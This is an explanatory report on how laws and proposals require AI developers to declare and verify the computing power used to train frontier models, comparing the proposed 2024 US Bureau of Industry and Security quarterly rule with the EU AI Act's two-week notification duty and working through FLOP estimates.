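# Declaring and Verifying the Computing Power Used to Train Frontier AI

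## What is declared, and what it means to verify it

Some laws require, and several proposed treaties would require, AI developers to tell a public authority how much computing power they own, or how much they have used or intend to use to train a model. This requirement usually applies only to the largest projects, those training "frontier" models that match or surpass the most capable existing ones. Training such a model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running together for months.

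The proposals are fairly conventional about who should receive a declaration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme in which developers declare a planned run to their own government or to a designated international body, and the companies that rent out chips check the declaration before granting access. Timing is harder to decide, because lawmakers can require a declaration at any point from the planning of the data centre to the completion of the model, and it is quite unclear how useful one still is once the computation is over.

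### The vocabulary

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the training compute of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the compute a developer has used to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

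A training run is a planned period of computation that produces or changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, used 16,384 chips. It is becoming harder to identify a start and finish to declare for a run because, as Erben and colleagues point out, some developers may be moving towards models that they update continuously.

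A cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. A data centre is the facility that houses the chips, and it may contain several clusters. The largest cluster that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) could identify in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. Researchers disagree about whether a cluster's chips must all be at one site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts only systems on one contiguous campus, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. Pilz and colleagues expect that shortages of electric power may push companies to distribute training runs across several sites, so a reporting duty that covers only single campuses could miss some of the largest runs.

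The threshold is the amount of training compute or cluster capacity above which a duty applies; the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. The trigger is the event that starts the duty to declare, such as a decision to train, the start of training or the crossing of the threshold. The reporting window is the time between the trigger and the deadline. If the trigger is the start of training and the law allows 14 days, a developer that starts on 1 March has until 15 March to declare. A declaration on 20 March would miss the deadline. One on 10 March would be on time, but the authority would learn of the run only after nine days of training, a delay the rule allows. People call both declarations "late", although the developer is at fault only in the first case.

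A declaration is a formal statement to an authority that an activity or facility exists or is planned. Verification means checking such statements with evidence that does not rest on the declarer's word alone, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board insists that self-reporting cannot replace it. Baker and colleagues, who adapted their framework from the one that international nuclear inspectors use, divide verification into checks for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if its contents are true, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 3 × 10²⁵ fails the first check. It is complete if it covers everything the developer had to declare, so a developer that truthfully reports one large run but omits another fails the second.

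Completeness is probably the harder of the two to establish, because an inspector looking for an undeclared run has no document to start from. A developer might use a declared cluster for a run it never mentions, or it might own a cluster that nobody knows about. For declared clusters, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the operator keep a registry of workloads and show that enough of the available chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. This would not reveal a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a developer with something to hide will pick whichever check is least likely to catch it.

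A developer can pass both checks and still not be compliant. For example, it might fully declare a run that lacked a required approval, hoping that nobody at the authority notices.

### Clusters, plans and finished runs

Lawmakers can require a developer to declare that it possesses a cluster, that it plans a run, or that it has finished one.

Possession is the simplest of the three facts. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Declaring possession is also comparatively easy for the owner to accept. Baker and colleagues note that details of how a company uses its chips include its most valuable secrets, its model weights and algorithms, while details of a data centre are less directly useful to a competitor. However, an authority that knows about a cluster still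 knows very little about what the owner does with it.

The value of declaring a planned run depends on how far ahead the developer declares it. Erben and colleagues set out what a developer typically knows at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, during infrastructure planning, it has only an approximate model size and an upper limit on the compute available. One to three months before, it has a design and a preliminary training plan. It has a final configuration and a high-confidence estimate only in about the last two weeks, when it commits the chips. These intervals are approximate because they draw on limited public information and informal conversations with company employees, and practice varies between companies. Even so, the trade-off seems robust: an authority that wants early notice has to accept rough numbers, and some of the plans it hears about will change.

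Once a run is over, the developer knows the total computing power used, and there is a model to examine. Erben and colleagues mark this stage as too late for preventive governance. That is true if prevention means stopping or altering the training, but less clearly true if the danger lies in the model's release.

How much this matters depends on why the authority wants the declaration. It may want early warning so that it can prepare or object. In an example from Erben and colleagues, an authority that needed four weeks to assemble the staff and equipment to evaluate a model would have to hear from the developer at least four weeks before the model was complete. Or the authority may want a basis for inspection. Inspectors need a claim to compare with the evidence, which is why Baker and colleagues place declarations before verification, and enforcement after it. A declaration can also serve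 as a record for later accountability. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might one day treat training compute as an indicator that harm was foreseeable, and a court could do that only if someone had recorded the figure.

A declared cluster gives inspectors a place to inspect and gives the authority long notice that somebody could carry out a large run, but it is nearly useless as a record of what anyone trained there. A report on a finished run is an excellent record, and inspectors can work from it if the evidence survives, but it gives no warning of the training. A declared plan is well suited to early warning but is a weak record, because the run may not go as planned. Whether a declaration comes too late therefore depends on what the authority meant to do with it.

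### Why lawmakers use computing power

Governments worry about what a model can do and what harm might follow, and compute measures neither directly. Its great advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test, either from the size of the model and its data or from the chips and days set aside for the run. Others can check the figure after the run. Training near the frontier also costs millions of dollars, so a threshold set there spares universities and small companies. Pistillo and colleagues count this advantage among the main attractions of using compute.

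The chips are also hard to overlook. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in early 2025, as much as 250,000 households. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is at New Carlisle, where Amazon runs it for the AI company Anthropic. By November 2026 it had reached about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds these sites through company announcements, satellite images and building permits, and can estimate their power from the visible cooling equipment. No other ingredient of AI leaves comparable traces. Baker and colleagues considered whether inspectors could account for electricity or algorithms instead, but concluded that electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little physical space.

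This visibility is limited. Pilz and colleagues searched public sources for AI supercomputers worldwide and estimated that they had found only 10 to 20% of total capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. An authority with the legal power to demand documents should find more. But even a complete list of data centres would not show what each one is used for, since an operator can divide a data centre among many users and tasks. Visible hardware is therefore more useful for checking declared clusters than for checking declared training runs.

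The remaining argument is that compute has tracked capability. Over the past decade, developers increased the compute used to train their largest language models by about eight orders of magnitude, and the models became far more capable. A comparison of 231 language models, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, shows that those trained with more compute were better at predicting text. Compute is a much poorer guide to performance on any particular task, and its overall link to capability has weakened as developers find other ways to improve their models. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a threshold should be used to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to judge whether a model is dangerous. That may be enough for a duty to declare, since a developer that crosses the threshold has to send some information but does not lose permission to train.

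### From chips to days

To find out when a run will cross a threshold, multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip and by the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier calculations, and Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the typical range for language models. For NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, the peak is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. A cluster of 100,000 such chips at 40% utilisation therefore delivers:

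100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At that rate, the cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days. It passes 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for training runs in the 2023 US executive order, in about 29 days. A cluster ten times as fast passes 10²⁶ FLOP in about 3 days. The table applies the same assumptions to clusters of several sizes.

| H100 chips, or equivalent | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Total after 90 days |
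|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 18 days | 177 days | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 200,000 (Colossus, March 2025) | 1.4 days | 14 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

These times rest on rough assumptions. At 20% utilisation the 29 days become 58, and at 60% they become 19. Switching to 8-bit numbers, which typically doubles the peak speed, would halve any of these times. Under all of these assumptions, the slower rows of the table are becoming obsolete. Epoch AI estimated that the largest single site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and found that the record had doubled every seven months. A developer that used the whole of the 2026 site for one run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in just under four days. Few developers may do that, since they also need chips to serve their customers,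 so these times are best read as the shortest that the hardware allows.

A training run may cross a threshold months before it finishes. Erben and colleagues report that frontier runs usually last two to four months. A developer that trains for 90 days on 100,000 chips crosses 10²⁶ FLOP with two months left and ends at about three times the threshold. On a million chips, it crosses on the third day and ends at 31 times the threshold. The gap between crossing and finishing is likely to widen, because the length of training runs has grown by only about 1.2 times a year since 2010, by Epoch AI's count, while the largest sites more than triple their capacity in a year.

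Suppose that a developer must declare a training run within 14 days of crossing 10²⁶ FLOP. On 100,000 chips, the deadline falls on day 43, when the run has used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has nearly seven weeks left. On a million chips, it falls on day 17, when more than ten weeks remain but the run has already used almost six times the threshold amount. A run of only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a million chips would finish on the sixth day, eleven days before the deadline.

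## The United States reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 required companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters to the federal government. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information about industries that matter to national defence.

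Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023). The first applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of their safety tests. The second applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

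The order left the exact thresholds to the Secretary but set interim ones. They covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered any cluster whose machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and could together in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

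That capacity corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips in the usual 16-bit format, or about 50,000 in 8-bit. The order did not specify which format to use. The two main thresholds were reasonably consistent, because the owners who had to declare a cluster were roughly those who could train a declarable model in a month. But a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would pass the biological threshold of 10²³ FLOP in about three days, so the government could learn little from a list of large clusters about who might train a biological model.

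### From a survey to a quarterly filing

The Commerce Department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and surveys defence suppliers. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The law firm Winston & Strawn notes that, under the Bureau's existing regulations, nobody had to report anything until they received a survey. The Bureau therefore had to know beforehand which companies to survey.

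The rule that the Bureau proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September would have made reporting automatic. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. If they carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months, they had to notify the Bureau by email every quarter. The notifications were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The one due on 15 April, for example, had to include everything planned until 15 October. (The Bureau's introduction to the rule counts the six months from the end of the quarter instead, which would stop the April look-ahead at 30 September.)

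After a company submitted a notification, the Bureau would reply with questions about its training plans, weights, security and test results, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If the Bureau told the company that a notification or answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it. If the Bureau wanted an answer clarified, the company had seven days to respond, although it could ask for more time. Once a company had reported something in one quarter, it had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing further to report before it could stop filing.

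The Bureau kept the 10²⁶ threshold for training runs, left biological models to a separate survey, and changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Dropping that requirement would help the rule cover runs that companies spread over several sites. But the rule still refers to "data center networking", and it is unclear whether that includes long-distance links between sites.

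### Planned runs and sudden ones

The table shows when a developer would have had to declare a run if the rule had been in force in 2025, both for a run planned five months ahead and for one started on the day of the decision. Filings were due two weeks into a new quarter, so the date depends on whether the developer made the decision before or after the 15th.

| Developer decides | Run starts | Declaration due | Timing |
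|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | 10 September | 15 April | 148 days before the start |
| 16 April | 16 September | 15 July | 63 days before the start |
| 2 April | 2 April | 15 April | 13 days after the start |
| 16 April | 16 April | 15 July | 90 days after the start |

The look-ahead works well for runs planned five months in advance. Even if the developer narrowly misses a filing date, the Bureau has two months' notice, enough to send questions and read the answers before training begins, although the figures would still be rough.

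The look-ahead gives no advance notice of a run that starts on 16 April without prior planning. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, such a run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP around 15 May and reach about three times that amount by 15 July, when the declaration falls due. A run of only two months would be over by mid-June. If the developer filed its notification on 15 July, the Bureau could send questions that day at the earliest, and the answers would be due on 14 August, 120 days after the run started. The developer would have met every deadline, because the rule allows the declaration to follow the activity.

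The rule is also slightly unclear about how the developer would have had to report a run that began and ended between two filings. In its introduction, the Bureau says that quarterly reports cover both activities that took place during the quarter and planned ones, much as chemical plants file both forecasts and reports under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rule itself requires a notification from anyone who "engages in" a large run, but the only contents it specifies are the activities planned for the next six months. The Bureau presumably meant to include finished runs.

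A developer needs time to assemble 100,000 chips, but a company that already owns a large cluster can switch it to a new training run much faster. So the rule would probably have given good notice of most runs that needed new hardware, but unreliable notice of runs on existing hardware.

### What the commenters wanted

The Bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule. Trade associations thought it too demanding. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called for filing once or twice a year, and for 60 days rather than 30 to answer the Bureau's questions. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also preferred filing once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted filing only once a year.

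The three associations objected mainly to the workload. The Bureau had estimated 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. All three associations divided 5,000 by 15, got about 333 hours per company, and said the true figure would be higher. The Chamber said each report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. The 333 hours is the minimum implied by the Bureau's estimate, not the maximum as the Chamber described it, because fewer companies would each spend more of the 5,000 hours. For example, five companies would spend 1,000 hours each.

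Even that is about half a year of one employee's time, for a company that can run 100,000 chips for a month. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported the rule, called the cost of compliance minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running clusters. This seems right for the companies the Bureau expected the rule to cover. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but the Bureau judged that all companies above the thresholds were well-resourced technology firms.

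The associations had a better point about the Bureau's own workload, since early notice is of little use if officials don't have time to read it. CCIA doubted that officials could quickly review so much information every quarter, and SIIA thought the volume might make the reports less useful. CCIA suggested that a company with no new developments should only have to confirm that it was still operating what it had already reported. The Bureau had promised something similar in its introduction to the rule.

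Less frequent filing would have delayed the declaration of some runs, a drawback the associations did not discuss. With one filing a year, on 15 January, and the same six-month look-ahead, a developer that decided in April to start a run in September would not have had to declare it until the following January, about four months after it started. With filings in January and July, the developer would have had to declare that run in July, but a run started at short notice just after a filing date could have gone undeclared for six months, longer than frontier runs usually last. None of the three associations proposed a longer look-ahead or a separate report for unplanned runs.

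Several of the rule's supporters thought even quarterly filing left too large a gap. MIRI (2024), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found the schedule generally appropriate but asked for an additional report when a company unexpectedly decides on a run above the threshold, "for example within one business week". For the run that starts on 16 April, this would move the deadline from 15 July to about 23 April. MIRI pointed out that such reports would also remove an incentive to start risky runs just after filing. It recommended keeping the interval between regular filings in proportion to the typical length of a large training run, so that filings could become more frequent if runs became shorter.

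IAPS, an AI policy think tank, likewise recommended extra reports on sudden breakthroughs in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Other supporters wanted extra reports to depend on what a model could do. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for notice within a week of discovering unforeseen dangerous capabilities. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with imminent implications for national defence. Such reports may be more useful to the government than a compute figure, but they do not replace notice of a training run, because the developer has no capabilities to report until it has trained and tested a model.

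The commenters agreed far more about confidentiality. The Defense Production Act already barred officials from disclosing the reports unless the president decided that secrecy harmed the national defence. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted an exemption from public-records requests, and SIIA asked the Bureau to clarify whether it would grant one. Commenters on both sides worried about sending reports by email. SIIA warned that sending an encrypted attachment in one message and its password in another offers little protection once an intruder has access to the inbox. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, welcomed the rule in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) but asked for end-to-end encryption and strict access controls. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. MIRI wanted the strongest protection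 for the most sensitive technical details, but warned the Bureau not to treat secrecy as a reason to collect too little.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Center for Data Innovation, raised a more basic objection. The think tank argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that the Bureau should choose models by their performance. It also doubted that open-source projects, whose contributors may work informally and across borders, could say who "owns" the weights. MIRI conceded that compute was an imperfect proxy but considered it the best available. A performance threshold would also be of little use for getting advance notice of a training run.

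### The means of checking

On paper, the government had strong powers to check what companies told it. The Defense Production Act allows the president to demand reports and records, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The Bureau held this authority by delegation. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned that companies that failed to notify the government could be compelled to produce information, criminally prosecuted, or both.

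The proposed rule made little use of these powers. It contained no schedule of inspections and no independent measurement of compute. The Bureau would routinely have sent companies questions and returned any filing with missing information, but a company could have hidden a training run and still submitted a complete filing.

Some commenters tried to fill this gap with evidence from parties other than the developers. Chaudhry proposed a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chip-makers would report large sales and data centres would report their hardware, so that officials could compare these records with the developers' reports. He wanted security features on the chips to provide a further check later. He also asked for a confidential channel through which employees could report risks, and IAPS recommended a voluntary channel for staff and outsiders. The executive order also sought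 reports from third parties, but not about American developers. It told the Commerce Department to propose requiring US cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security may not have seen much need for more, because it justified the rule mainly as a study of the defence industry. It wanted to know which companies could build advanced models, whether the armed forces could rely on those models, and whether the government should support their development. A report that arrives three months into a training run is still useful for these purposes. But the Bureau also said the information would help ensure that models met strict safety standards and had limited risk of misuse by adversaries. The same report would have been much less useful to an official who wanted to raise a safety concern before a model existed. The rule also did not require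 developers to wait for the Bureau's reaction before they began training.

### What the scheme produced

In its proposal, the Bureau described only one collection of reports, the January 2024 survey. It said it had received information through the survey, but did not say how many companies it surveyed or how many replies it received. Judging from SIIA's comments, the survey appears to have covered performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators, and the circumstances in which a company would pause development or deployment. Companies may have had few large runs to describe, since the Bureau noted in September 2024 that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

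The quarterly reporting seems never to have started. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the Commerce Department had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the rule was meant to carry out. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a later administration could in principle have used it for another survey. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reporting requirements explicitly, but Congress had not done so when Trump revoked the order.

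## The European Union's two-week notification rule

The European Union's AI Act sets a separate two-week notification deadline for each large model, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security would have collected declarations on four fixed dates a year. The two weeks start when the model passes a compute threshold, or when it becomes known that it will. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies from outside the EU.

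Article 51 of the Act sets the threshold, and Article 52 establishes the duty to notify. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages give the text as of 27 July 2026. By then, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended other parts of the Act but not these two articles.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act places extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to threaten public health, security or society on a large scale. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than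 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, but it was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

A developer can contest the presumption by arguing, in its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer. The Commission accepts forecasts of test scores as evidence, but not the argument that safeguards will keep the risk down. The extra duties continue to apply while it decides. Erben and colleagues expect developers to find it difficult to make this case before training, when they can do little more than compare the planned model with existing ones. A developer seeking an exemption may therefore prefer to notify late.

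### Crossing the threshold and expecting to cross it

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks therefore start when the running total of training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP or when the developer learns that it will, which can be months earlier.

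Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, starting on 10 March. If the decision counts as knowledge, the notification is due by 15 March. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day, 12 March, so a deadline counted from the crossing would fall on 26 March. By then the run would have used more than five times the threshold.

Article 52 does not specify which trigger takes precedence when both occur. The natural reading is that the earlier one does, since the second trigger would otherwise achieve little. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. It states that training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can know before training is complete whether a model will meet the threshold. It does not say that they know this before training starts.

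The Commission reasons in its guidelines that planning and allocation come before pre-training, the large run that builds a model's general capabilities, so developers should estimate the total compute before they begin this run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have at most two weeks to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, they must keep track of actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. On this reading, crossing the threshold starts the two-week period only if the developer did not foresee it. For example, a developer might plan a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and decide halfway through to double its length. It would then have two weeks to notify, because it knows that the model will meet the threshold, although the run has used only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

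The guidelines are not binding on developers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that waits to notify until its training run crosses the compute threshold takes a legal risk.

The notification can be short. The Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. It does not list the run's start date or the cluster's location, both of which an inspector would want. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest likely duration of the run, and its expected completion date. Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for a reply before training.

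The duty may also not cover some large training runs. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission evidently does not think this exempts a model still in training but meant for release. But a developer that trains a model purely for internal research could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

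### Which computation counts

The threshold applies to a cumulative total. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and other training after the main run. They must also count the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless that data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers. Operations count equally whether the chips use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

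Erben and colleagues would have excluded synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They compare it to an ordinary dataset and point out that an auditor can hardly tell which model generated it. But they acknowledge that another recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

The counting rules can change when a model crosses the threshold. If a developer uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on private synthetic data, 7 × 10²⁴ on pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ on further training, no single stage reaches the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the model crosses halfway through the last stage. An inspector who looked only at the pre-training run would miss the crossing. The Commission also treats everything a developer later builds on the same pre-training run as one model, so the total can keep growing after release.

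Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true total is almost 1.2 × 10²⁵, so continued tracking is important for models estimated to be just below the threshold.

### When a developer knows

Erben and colleagues examined what "becomes known" could mean in practice. They wrote their study for the Commission's research centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They divide a model's development into six "knowledge points", with the developer more certain of the final compute at each one. The last column of the table adds the two weeks that Article 52 allows.

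| Knowledge point | When it comes | What the developer has | Deadline two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate size of the model, maximum compute available | 2.5–11.5 months before training |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | A design, the amount of data, a preliminary plan | 2–11 weeks before |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and estimates from smaller trial runs | Between 4 weeks before and the first day |
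| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | A final configuration and committed chips | Between the first day and almost 2 weeks into training |
| Start of training | First day | Measurements of actual use | 2 weeks into training |
| Completion | Typically 2–6 months after the start | The final total | 2 weeks after training ends |

The authors choose the fourth point, when the developer commits resources, because the developer can then estimate the compute with confidence but has not yet used most of it. They consider the start of training late for prevention because the developer has already committed significant resources by then.

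If the two weeks run from the commitment, however, they can end after training has begun. A developer that commits its chips three days before the start has until the eleventh day of training to notify. A run on 100,000 H100s would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP more than a week earlier. The Act sets no shorter limit, but the words "without delay" should shorten the wait, because a developer that already has its estimate would struggle to justify waiting another 13 days.

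The study is also inconsistent about when the commitment happens. Its table of knowledge points gives a range of a few days to two weeks before training. In its summary, developers typically know one to three weeks ahead, but the recommended first notification comes when they finalise the allocation of compute, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". If developers commit three or four weeks ahead, the Commission would always hear before training starts, but if they commit only a few days ahead, it might not. Practice varies, so either figure could be right for a given company.

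Developers of the largest models may know that they will cross the threshold much sooner than the study suggests. Erben and colleagues worry about the accuracy of early estimates, but a developer only needs to know whether its training compute will exceed the threshold. A company that plans to use 100,000 H100s for 90 days expects to reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 30 times the threshold. Even if this estimate were ten times too high, the model would still cross it. Months ahead, the company is mainly uncertain about whether it will go through with the plan.

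The Commission also seems to favour an early date. It expects a notification once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, a lower bar than the "reasonable certainty" Erben and colleagues have in mind. When the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected even companies that only planned to train such a model for the EU market to notify it within two weeks. But it also wants estimates accurate to within 30%, which few developers could provide a year in advance.

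Until a court or the Commission settles what "becomes known" means, the EU rule is probably better than the proposed American one at catching sudden runs, and may be worse at catching planned ones. A developer that decided on 16 April to start training the same day would have to notify the Commission by 30 April, eleven weeks before the Bureau's deadline. If the developer planned the run five months ahead, the Bureau would hear of it at least two months before the start, but the Commission might hear only around the start if "becomes known" refers to when the chips are committed.

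Starting the duty to notify when the developer commits to a run also assumes that there is one distinct run. A developer that updates the same model continuously has no single moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty could then begin when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. They do not propose a length for that period. If it were too short, the developer could delay notification by planning only a few weeks at a time.

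Large-scale post-training, which improves an existing model with further computation, may need fewer experiments because the developer already has a design, so several knowledge points can fall within a few weeks or disappear. The compute used for post-training is also no longer negligible. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on it. If another developer pre-trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then spent the same share on post-training, the total would be just over 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would cross the threshold during post-training. Where one company pre-trains a model and another improves it, Erben and colleagues would require notification once it is reasonably certain that the combined total will exceed the threshold. The second company can only judge this if it knows how much compute the first one used.

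They recommend two further notifications, a more detailed one after training and another once the developer has finalised the model. These would provide the information about risks that an early notification cannot contain. Article 52 requires only the first notification.

### Two ways to estimate a run

The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips (N), the length of the run in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the utilisation (U):

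C = N × L × H × U

The parameter-based estimate uses the number of parameters (P), the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens (D), the short pieces of text on which it trains:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only part of its network for each token, P includes only the parameters in use.

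Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter-based estimate is therefore:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues consider the difference small enough to recommend the simple formula in most cases.

For the hardware-based estimate, they report that Meta used 16,384 H100s but not how long the run took. Suppose it took 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

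16,384 × (6.05 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two results agree to within about 5%, but only because these assumptions suit the model. At 20% utilisation the hardware-based estimate would be 2.0 × 10²⁵, and at 60% it would be 5.9 × 10²⁵. All of these estimates exceed the EU threshold, so the uncertainty would not affect the duty to notify for a model of this size.

Erben and colleagues generally prefer the hardware-based estimate for regulation because it reveals fewer secrets and includes all the computation the chips did, whatever the training technique. But it cannot separate computation that counts towards the threshold from computation that doesn't, so a developer that runs safety tests on the same chips needs the parameter-based method or detailed records to subtract the computation those tests used.

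### Comparing the two estimates

The two methods use different facts, so an authority can check one against the other. To understate its compute, a developer would have to misreport its chip count or running time as well as its parameters or tokens, and keep all of these consistent with its other disclosures. Erben and colleagues would therefore require every developer to report both estimates. The Commission lets developers choose any suitable method, so it may have to request a second estimate to make the comparison.

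Estimates made in good faith can still differ. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and earlier research cited in the study found differences of up to a factor of 2. Likely causes include misjudging utilisation and using the wrong number format, such as when an inspector assumes that an 8-bit run used 16-bit numbers.

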